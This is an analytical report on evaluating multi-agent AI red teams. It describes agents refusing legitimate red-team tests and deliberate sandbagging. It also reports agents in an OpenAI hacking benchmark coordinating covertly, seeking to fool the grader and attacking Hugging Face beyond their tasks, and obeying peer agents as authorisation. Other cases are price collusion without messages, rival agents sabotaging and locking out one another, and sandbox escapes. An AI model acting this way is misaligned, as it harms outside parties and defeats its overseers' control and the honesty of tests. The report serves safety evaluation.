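The security company Dreadnode has an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses ways to attack another AI model, runs the attacks and scores the results. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote Dreadnode's paper, says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refused to put together a legitimate test because its model judged the operator's goal harmful. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge in its study of Meta's Llama Scout, in which one operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours.

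Dheekonda's account shows that a model can refuse a request made for an honest purpose. He gave no refusal rate, so his account doesn't establish how common such refusals are. A model asked to plan an attack often can't tell a professional tester from a criminal.

### Saboteurs who start to cooperate

An agent can also accept the attacker's role and then gradually abandon it. This happened in a preliminary experiment on whether democratic institutions could protect a group from saboteurs. Ten agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds, using noisy signals from a prediction market. The researchers told some agents to increase the group's resources and others to reduce them while appearing to make reasonable choices.

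They varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90% and tried three ways of making decisions. In direct democracy, every agent voted on each investment. In representative democracy, the agents elected decision-makers. In liquid democracy, agents could delegate their votes flexibly, depending on how well others had performed.

The institutions broke down only when a very high share of the agents were prompted to act as saboteurs. This is less reassuring than it sounds because those agents drifted towards cooperation despite explicit instructions to do the opposite, so fewer committed sabotage than were prompted to.

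Even slow drift can make a large difference over 30 rounds. Suppose nine of the ten agents start as saboteurs, and before each later round every remaining saboteur has a 5% chance of switching to cooperation for good. The expected number of saboteurs in round $t$ is

$$9 \times 0.95^{\,t-1}$$

This number falls below the six needed for a majority in round 9 and is about two by round 30. The label "90% adversarial" would therefore describe only the beginning of the run.

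The voting rule also tends to make the threshold high. Under direct democracy, six saboteurs can win every vote between two options, while five can only tie if the honest agents vote together. A smaller group has to persuade some honest agents or exploit a split among them. So even perfectly loyal saboteurs might need a large share to win by numbers alone, and we would learn little from this about how the institution copes with clever ones.

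The experiment shows that enough saboteurs can make these institutions fail in this game, even if the saboteurs waver. It also shows that a prompt alone didn't keep these agents in role, so it can't show how many committed saboteurs an institution could withstand. It would also be unsafe to rank the three kinds of democracy using such results, because agents may drift out of role faster under one than another. An elected saboteur, for example, might become more cooperative after making promises to voters.

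A simple control would help show whether an institution survives because it is strong or because its attackers are weak. Evaluators could replace the prompted saboteurs with a script that always votes for the worst investment. If four scripted saboteurs bring down an institution that survives seven prompted ones, the prompted agents were poor attackers. A script can't persuade anyone, so a capable and committed agent should be able to do more damage than it does.

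### What a better-prepared saboteur can do

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a different game, in which four agents shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents negotiated and then chose how much to take. When all four ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it ran out after about five rounds on average.

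This agent had much more than a short instruction to guide it. Before the game, another model wrote several plans for it, each specifying what to say and how much to take in every round. The software discarded plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the intended behaviour, and kept the highest-scoring plan. After each round, a model revised the rest of the plan in response to what the other players had done.

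Kulshreshtha and colleagues removed parts of this process to test their effect. They measured damage with a health score that combines five measures, including how long the resource lasted and how fairly the agents shared it. A healthy group scores 100. The score was 51.1 when the saboteur had a single unchecked plan, 23.0 when the software checked and ranked several plans, and 16.1 when it also revised the plan each round. An evaluator who tested only the single plan would have badly underestimated the damage the saboteur could do.

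The two games have very different thresholds, because one agent can overfish alone but can't outvote nine others. The fishing saboteur was also partly scripted, so its success doesn't show that an agent would stay hostile without such close direction. The dependence on preparation does carry over. Evaluators also need a run with no adversary. Groups running on Mistral-7B, a small model, exhausted the resource after one round even when every agent was supposed to cooperate, so a saboteur could have done no further damage.

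An agent can stay in role and still play it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and used a language model to deduct points for out-of-character behaviour. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and merely selfish ones. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 played both and wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits.

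Acting in a story is very different from sabotaging a network, but a crude saboteur would be a problem in any test that depends on deceit. If an agent makes open threats when it should be quietly winning trust, its teammates will notice, and the defence will look better than it is. General ability may also be a poor guide to choosing the attacker. GLM-4.6 played villains best in Yi and colleagues' test but ranked only tenth on a leaderboard for general conversation.

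### Helpful-only models and other remedies

The most direct way to avoid refusals is to use a helpful-only model, which outside evaluators can usually get only from its developer. Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on simulated social media. The agent had to obtain phone numbers and email addresses, create accounts, post and track the results. It had to keep this up for several simulated weeks while the platforms banned accounts and limited how often it could post. Sometimes the operator changed the goal halfway through.

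There were two scenarios. One was a campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other was an attempt to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each eight times at the hardest level and reported the median score out of 32:

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
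| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions of all four models refused. If Anthropic had tested only those, the four would have looked equally harmless, and it would have missed the 5-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on voter suppression. It is still hard to tell from the scores how dangerous the models are. Opus 5 earned most of the available points, but Anthropic judged that it would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. The test also used only one agent, so it isn't evidence about what a team could do.

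Partial refusal is easier to miss than total refusal. If a model refuses most runs of an attack and attempts the rest, the success rate can be low but believable, and nobody may think to check for refusals. When Anthropic tested the fully trained Opus 5 as a coding agent in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests 89% of the time.

Testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker could do if the model never refused. Most attackers have to use the released version, so evaluators who want to estimate attackers' current chances of success should report results for both. Removing refusals doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay in the attacker role for 30 rounds.

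Evaluators without a helpful-only model can replace a model that refuses with another, as Dreadnode did. The switch did little harm to Dreadnode's test because the attacker was only a tool for finding flaws in Llama Scout. Switching models matters much more when the attacking team is itself being evaluated. The orchestrator is often the agent that refuses, and in the mixed Claude teams described earlier, the choice of orchestrator affected the score far more than the choice of subagents.

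One way to measure the effect of a switch is to run both teams on a harmless task with a similar structure, such as tracing a fault across several machines. If the original team succeeds 60% of the time and the mixed team 45%, the substitute is probably a weaker orchestrator, and the mixed team's score on the attack is probably too low.

For drift, the scaffold can instead repeat each agent's goal at the start of every round. This adds very little to token use. A 200-token reminder for each of ten agents over 30 rounds adds 60,000 tokens, not counting any rereading. If the drift stops, the agents had probably lost track of the goal in a long history. If it continues, they are more likely inclined to cooperate, and the red team may need another model or fine-tuning.

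Repeating the goal leaves the planning to the agent, while giving it a detailed plan, like the one in the fishing game, does some of the planning for it. Evaluators who want to know what the agents would do on their own could therefore give them only the goal and count drift as part of the result.

### Abilities that a model hides

A model that holds back may show no sign of it in its transcripts. Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, which they train to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the hidden ability by using the password, then test whether someone without the password could recover the same performance.

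*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a model's hidden abilities. When no demonstrations were available, rewarding the model for good answers often worked too, but less reliably. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) also tested whether such abilities could be recovered.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by setting two groups of researchers against each other. One group trained five models, two of which hid an ability. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. The second group had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

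With 160 person-hours and no permission to train them, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and missed a dishonest one, code-named Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. Changing the prompts helped little because honest models also improved with some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task.

The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained each model on a single correct demonstration of a task, which exposed Cedar. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the same method restored the other dishonest model's performance. But the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because an honest model also improved by 10 points after this training. The method is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving that a model was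 hiding something.

Training that targets refusals did not improve the dishonest models, so a helpful-only model may not always do its best. When a model was holding back on only one task, training it on a different task did not stop it from holding back. An evaluator who suspects agents of hiding their hacking ability probably needs to train them on demonstrations of hacking.

As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, these results may be optimistic, because a password lock could be easier to undo than underperformance that a model chooses for its own reasons. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), includes models with a tougher lock, which changes their internal representations as well as their answers when the password is missing. Supplying the beginning of the model's response recovered part of the hidden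 ability without the password or any training.

Another difficulty with fine-tuning a team is that a demonstration may teach the agents something new. In Taylor and colleagues' test, training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves. A team trained on one successful attack could likewise memorise the route through that network. Evaluators should therefore test the team on a different network. They should also train a team of agents they believe to be honest, to see how much the demonstration improves agents that are not hiding any ability.

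### Classifying failed team runs

Evaluators have to read what the agents did to find refusals and half-hearted attempts. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of single agents attempting 71 hacking tasks. The transcripts came from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, and each model attempted every task ten times.

One model, which the institute calls B4, refused in about 30% of its attempts, usually by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. The scaffold marked the apology as a wrong answer and told the model to continue, so it apologised again. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the scores, these runs looked like persistent failure at difficult tasks.

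Other models began the work and then gave up without openly refusing. They said the task was impossible, asked an absent user for help or gave the user instructions. One wrote a long farewell addressed to "My dearest friend". Three models included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold required one in nearly every message.

The institute needed several methods to find all this, because each can miss problems that another would catch. For example, a keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of the transcripts from another model, B5, but a language model that scanned a sample of messages for refusals found almost nothing. The scanner read only B5's written comments, and more than three-quarters of them were empty.

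With several agents, evaluators also need to know who failed and whether the others could have carried on. The institute's checks can be extended into a procedure for team runs:

1. Rule out undelivered messages, crashes and requests that the model provider blocked. A blocked request is a separate category from an agent's own refusal.
2. Search every agent's messages, tool inputs and submissions for refusals. Record which agent refused, at what point, and whether the team could still have succeeded without it.
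3. Plot each agent's tool calls over time. If they dry up while the agent writes long summaries or asks for help, it has probably given up.
4. Mark whether each agent's actions advanced the attack, made no difference or helped the defender. If the share that advanced the attack falls steadily while the agent remains active, it may be drifting out of its role.
5. Compare the agents' work with their performance on a harmless task that needs the same skills. A large gap is a reason to suspect that they are holding back, and to try fine-tuning if the evaluators have access.
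6. Only then classify the run as a lack of skill or a failure of coordination, such as duplicated work or a forgotten discovery.

Many runs will fit several categories. An agent might lose track of what it was doing, conclude that the task is impossible and then refuse to continue. Evaluators should label each run by the earliest problem that plausibly prevented success, which they can check with restarts like those described earlier. If an orchestrator refused, they can replace it with a helpful-only version of the same model and restart the run. If the team still fails, the refusal wasn't the only obstacle.

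It also helps to read some successful runs, because a teammate may have made up for a refusal that will cause trouble in other runs. Scanning transcripts is fairly cheap. The institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, and found that scanning each message separately was more reliable than scanning a whole transcript at once.

Separating refusals from other failures changes what evaluators can conclude from a score. Suppose a team attacks a network 40 times, succeeds in 14 runs, refuses in 12 and fails for other reasons in 14. Its raw success rate is 35%, or 50% if the refusals are left out. The 50% figure is a fair estimate only if the refused runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. They may have been more likely to succeed, since agents may refuse more often when an attack is going well and its purpose has become obvious. If every refused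 run would have succeeded, the rate would be 65%. Evaluators should publish all three numbers, and rerun the 12 refused attempts with a helpful-only model if they can get one.

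## Do agents coordinate when no scaffold tells them to?

The saboteurs in the voting experiment drifted away from an attack that researchers had told them to carry out. In July 2026, by contrast, agents at OpenAI organised an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had given each agent its own hacking exercise, but about 700 of them jointly attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began inside a test meant to measure agents individually, so it is evidence about how well such tests work as well as about security.

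### A test of isolated agents

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep the agents apart. Some had enough tokens to run for days. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

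Some agents found a shared channel even though no scaffold told them to coordinate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them six days on its premises to study the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

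In the first message, an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for help. It may well have been right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited with the specified vulnerability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

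OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to take part. This is awkward for evaluators, who need large token budgets to see what a model can do, because the runs with the best elicitation were also the most likely to stop being separate. Even so, the 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched.

Many agents on the message board already had a shortcut to their flag. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they looked for ways to make the shortcut seem legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about this grader. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

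### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task joined the board. It appears in the investigation as PHASEONE[big], the name it chose for itself with one part redacted. It had a much larger token budget than the agent that had started the board, and that agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] noticed that agents were duplicating one another's work and began giving out assignments, eventually hundreds.

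PHASEONE[big] was an orchestrator of sorts, but it had not started the other agents and could not dismiss them. They followed its assignments voluntarily and often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. PHASEONE[big] reached many agents, but it sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

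The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a shared file or project its "owner". In one case, a file that a small team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

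At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

The first agent to announce a personal mailbox received no messages in it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

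Builders normally put mailboxes, task ownership and a coordinator into a team scaffold. These agents made rough versions of them within five days. Evaluators who leave such parts out can't assume that the agents will go without them, especially in long runs.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Some of these experiments were impossible for a lone agent, because its run ends when it submits its answer and it never sees what the grader does next. With a message board, an agent could arrange for information about the grading to reach the others after its own run had ended. One volunteer, with technical help from several other agents, revealed part of the command that started the grader.

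Suppose an experiment eliminates the volunteer's remaining 10% chance of passing but raises the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The other agents gain 0.3 expected passes in total and the volunteer loses 0.1, so the experiment benefits the group, but an agent that cared only about its own score would refuse to run it.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing their flag too early. Recruiters exploited this. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already worthless, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent's reasoning suggests it gave in. A different agent agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget.

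The group could also learn from a single failure. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash it and never reported back. The others soon concluded the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Agents working separately could each have made the same mistake.

An agent that abandons its own task to help the group probably scores zero, however capable it is. ExploitGym's scoring could not distinguish such an agent from one that tried and failed.

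### Why so many joined the attack

More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
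| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined without an order because they expected to find something useful.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway, because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few refused to join. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a person and only three to six that considered it.

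The 90% figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary agent would be drawn in. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have needed little persuasion. Evaluators could separate the group's influence from this selection effect by giving randomly chosen agents access to a board in a sealed copy of the test and comparing their behaviour with that of agents without access.

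### How much did the coordination help?

OpenAI says the board amplified the agents' abilities well beyond what any one agent might have achieved alone. Wijk and colleagues more cautiously judge that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones by themselves. But they could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader, which was their main goal.

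That failure is hard to interpret too. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack, probably because something outside the test had ended their runs. The agents might have got further with another day, but extra time would not have raised the score of any agent that already had a valid flag.

Nobody ran the same number of agents with the same budgets and no shared channel, so there is no uncoordinated baseline. Such a baseline could have been strong. If each of 1,200 separate agents has a 0.1% chance of making some discovery, there is a 70% chance that at least one makes it. So a breakthrough that agents celebrated on the board might have happened without it.

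The board matters more when an attack needs a series of discoveries. Suppose it needs five, and each of the 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of making any particular one. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is then about 70%, so if the agents share what they find, the group makes all five with a probability of $0.70^5$, or about 17%. If they work separately, a single agent has to make all five itself, and the chance that any of them does is practically zero. A single agent with enough tokens and a good memory could still match the group, but more slowly.

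The real attack had some of this structure. One agent made the first two big discoveries, and a different agent made the third after the earlier results had circulated on the board. Sharing may have helped, but the first agent might also have made the third discovery alone.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigators found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

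The 1,200 agents read the same messages and copied one another, so they amount to about one observation of how often such a group forms. Agents at OpenAI had made similar boards in May and June, so July was not a one-off. But those cases aren't independent either, because the research model was in training while agents were using the earlier boards.

A proper comparison would run the same model on the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without a shared channel, and repeat each version several times. Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's research model, so they would have to use another one. They should also tell the agents how the grader works, because otherwise they might again measure how well a group pursues a mistaken belief.

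### Did training as subagents play a part?

OpenAI trains its leading models to hand work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. The agents on ExploitGym did not have this tool. OpenAI suspects that they carried over a habit of working together from settings where it had earned them rewards.

Its main evidence comes from a review of old training records. In rare cases, an agent without the tool had left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the system to send messages. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

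This explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI also trained the research model to be unusually persistent, and a persistent agent with an impossible task will eventually try almost anything, including asking for help. The model may also have learned to use message boards by using them in training, rather than by generalising from the official tool. Researchers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, only one of them on multi-agent tasks, and counting how often each uses a planted channel.

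Training as a subagent may also explain why agents obeyed one another so readily. A subagent has good reason to accept instructions from its orchestrator, but on an open board anyone can issue them. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it did not have permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

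Anderson thinks it would help to know whether other developers' agents learned similar habits from similar training. If subagent training is the main cause, developers can look for a fix there. If agents learn to seek help just from training on hard tasks, the problem is more general and more worrying.

The surrounding software also makes a large difference. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's normal prompt and scaffold could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. What happened in July is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would do the same.

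### Collusion without messages

The agents at OpenAI had to find a channel before they could work together, but agents in a pricing game run by Anthropic seemed to work together without one. Three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the textbook version, customers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

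Repeated rounds give sellers a reason not to undercut each other. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and compete for 30 customers. If all charge 16, each sells ten items and earns 60 per round. A seller that drops to 15 takes every customer and earns 150 in that round. But if its rivals respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. If all three had kept charging 16, it would have earned 180 after three rounds.

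When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would hurt them all, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each was charging.

The version with private messages is clear evidence of collusion, since the agents wrote down their agreement. The silent version is harder to interpret. Sellers also match prices when they compete fiercely, so evidence of collusion requires prices that stay well above cost. Even then, identical agents may have picked the same price independently. Hiding the price board can help separate these explanations. If the agents still choose the same high price, they are probably just thinking alike, but if prices diverge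 or fall, they had been using the board to coordinate.

Removing messages and shared folders may not give evaluators an uncoordinated baseline, because agents may still coordinate by watching one another's actions, as with the public board. On a practice network, a changed password could serve the same purpose as the price list.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents that meet by accident may also come into conflict. Anthropic had three copies of the same model work on one server in Claude Code. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and each started with no information about the other two. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

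All the models quickly assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own work as a rival's. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, and others when all but one gave up. In other episodes, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up and agreed on a truce, often asking for a human to step in.

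With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace. Their greater ability made them quicker to use force as well as better at stopping.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents set up a procedure for making a joint decision without being told to. They held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned what their users had asked for.

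A single-agent test would have missed all of this. Suppose a model completes the rewrite 95% of the time when it has the server to itself. If three agents each try to rewrite the same program in conflicting ways, at most one can succeed, so their average success rate cannot exceed one third, however capable the model is. If they agree to stop and wait for a person, they score 0%, though that may be the best outcome for the users.

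### Checking that runs are separate

Contact between agents can also spoil repeated runs of the same test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

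AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, so these agents had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, a situation much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. This small episode doesn't show how common such contact is, but it does show that runs can influence one another even when they don't overlap in time.

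If runs influence one another, evaluators have less evidence than they think. For $n$ runs whose results all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, the effective number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Forty runs with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective sample size of only about 4.5. Contact between agents can also change the measured success rate. If the first agent solves a range and leaves the solution where the next nine find and use it, the measured rate is 100%, even if an isolated agent would succeed only one time in ten.

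Evaluators can't assume that runs were separate just because they were designed to be. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. The prompt had stated that Claude had no internet access. OpenAI reported the same kind of fault, also in tests run by the company Irregular. Anthropic's review found about one incident per 47,000 runs, but one wrong setting can affect a whole batch, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular test.

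Evaluators can check for sharing between runs by putting a different harmless code word in each run's files and searching all the other transcripts for it. This would catch copied files and notes, but not advice that an agent had paraphrased. Evaluators can also search the agents' reasoning for mentions of other agents. One ExploitGym agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

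Another check is to compare agents that run together with agents that run one at a time, each with fresh copies of any shared services. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, something is probably passing between the runs, or the agents are competing for the same resources. Evaluators should run this comparison with the largest token budget they plan to use, since agents with short runs may never look for other agents.

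When agents that were meant to be isolated find a way to communicate, their score may not measure how well they perform either alone or as a team. Suppose 100 agents each attempt one task, and 30 of them would succeed alone. After they find a shared channel, five of the 30 give up their tasks to help the group, and ten of the other 70 succeed by using a teammate's method, so the score is 35. That is higher than the 30 they would have scored in isolation, but probably lower than a team would score, because a group with a proper channel and a common goal from the start might have solved 60.

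Excluding runs in which agents contacted one another inflates the success rate, because agents with impossible tasks are the most likely to seek contact. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 runs, of which 220 are on impossible tasks, and agents succeed in 60% of the other 780. The overall success rate is 47%. If 200 of the agents with impossible tasks contact one another and the evaluators exclude their runs, the rate rises to 59%, although no agent has done any better. The evaluators would need to repeat those 200 runs with the agents isolated from one another and report the impossible tasks separately.

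## How can evaluators tell when elicitation was good enough?

If the team still fails when evaluators keep every run separate and set aside the refusals, the agents may lack the ability or may need a better scaffold. No test can rule out the second explanation, because someone may build that scaffold later. But evaluators can report how much effort they put into elicitation, look for improvements they missed, and limit their conclusions to what their runs support.

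### What a multi-agent result has to report

A success rate of 20% means little on its own. Each of the items below rules out a mistake that readers could otherwise make:

| What to report | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Every scaffold tried, including the failures | The best score came from the only attempt |
| Hours of engineering work | Nobody could easily do better |
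| Total tokens across all agents | Coordination produced a gain that came from a larger budget |
| Number of runs of each arrangement | A lucky result is typical |
| Scores for one agent and for separate agents | The team gained something by communicating |
| Cause of each failure | Refusals and lost messages show a lack of skill |
| Scores at several token budgets | The agents had reached their limit |

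Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a BrowseComp team whose orchestrator could only start subagents and had a limit of 1 million tokens. Each subagent had a context window of 200,000 tokens. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of subagents or the total tokens they used, so readers can't compare the team's token use with that of the single agent, which could use up to 10 million.

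To plot score against budget, evaluators could save money by running each team once at the largest budget and recording its score as it passes each smaller one. This works only if the agents have no information about their token limit. Opus 4.6 had this information on BrowseComp, and an agent with 10 million tokens may spend the first million differently from one with only 1 million. An orchestrator with a large budget might also start more subagents.

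Evaluators can also plot success rate against engineering effort. Suppose a team's success rate is 5% after one week of work on the scaffold, 20% after two, 28% after three and 30% after four. A fifth week would probably add little. A team that went from 5% to 10%, 18% and 30% over the same four weeks has the same final score, but it stopped while its success rate was still rising quickly.

Evaluators also need a record of the exact configuration behind each run. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that test buyers should be able to learn months later whether a fault affected their runs. Irregular, for example, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single problem in one test scenario.

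A scaffold that brings out a model's hacking ability is also useful to hackers, so publishing it in full has a drawback. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers publish details of their elicitation, or at least demonstrate that it was good. For methods too dangerous to publish, it suggests offering more information to other developers, governments and auditors. Evaluators could publish a team's token use and the causes of its failures while keeping its prompts private.

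### Looking for remaining slack

Slack is the elicitation gap that remains after the evaluators' best attempt. The simplest way to test for it is to raise the token budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model reach harder tasks.

Before extending runs, evaluators can count how many failed runs hit the token limit. Opus 4.6 didn't reach its limit on most BrowseComp questions, but raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens still made a substantial difference on very hard ones. An average over all questions would partly hide this effect.

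A flat curve can mean that the agents have reached the limit of their ability, or that the scaffold gives them no good way to use extra tokens. If two agents are each waiting for the other to write, increasing the budget tenfold won't help. Evaluators therefore need to vary the scaffold as well as the token budget.

Evaluators can remove one component at a time and measure how the score changes, as He and colleagues did with Co-RedTeam. If the score barely changes without the shared notes, the agents may not need notes, or the notes may be so badly designed that the agents don't use them. Removing a component can also raise the score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with its thinking mode switched off, so evaluators who left every feature on would have underestimated it.

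Evaluators can also give the team a human-written plan in stages to find out which part it was missing. Suppose a team never breaks into a network by itself, succeeds in 40% of runs when evaluators point out the vulnerable server, and does no better when they reveal the rest of the plan. The team's weak point is finding the vulnerable server, so the evaluators should try extra scouts or a better scanning tool before they attribute the failures to the model.

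Evaluators can find a weak role by swapping one model. If a stronger orchestrator raises the success rate from 10% to 50% with the same subagents, the subagents can do their parts when directed well, so evaluators should work on the original orchestrator's instructions. The 50% isn't a score for the original model, but it is a warning that a modest improvement in that model could make the whole team much more dangerous. If a much weaker model does just as well in some role, the role probably contributes little, and its tokens might be more useful elsewhere.

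If none of these changes raises the score, these evaluators probably can't raise it much further, though others might.

### Letting outsiders try

In *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research invited outsiders to do the elicitation. They opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, so anyone could build a scaffold and enter it, and offered bounties totalling $7,500. AI teams placed in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

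That is a lot of elicitation for the money, but it is hard to estimate from a ranking against people how much capability was left unelicited. Many people enter such competitions casually, so a place in the top 10% doesn't imply professional skill. Entrants could also choose their models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents could reliably solve challenges that took a median human participant up to an hour, but the attacks that would benefit most from a team of agents take much longer.

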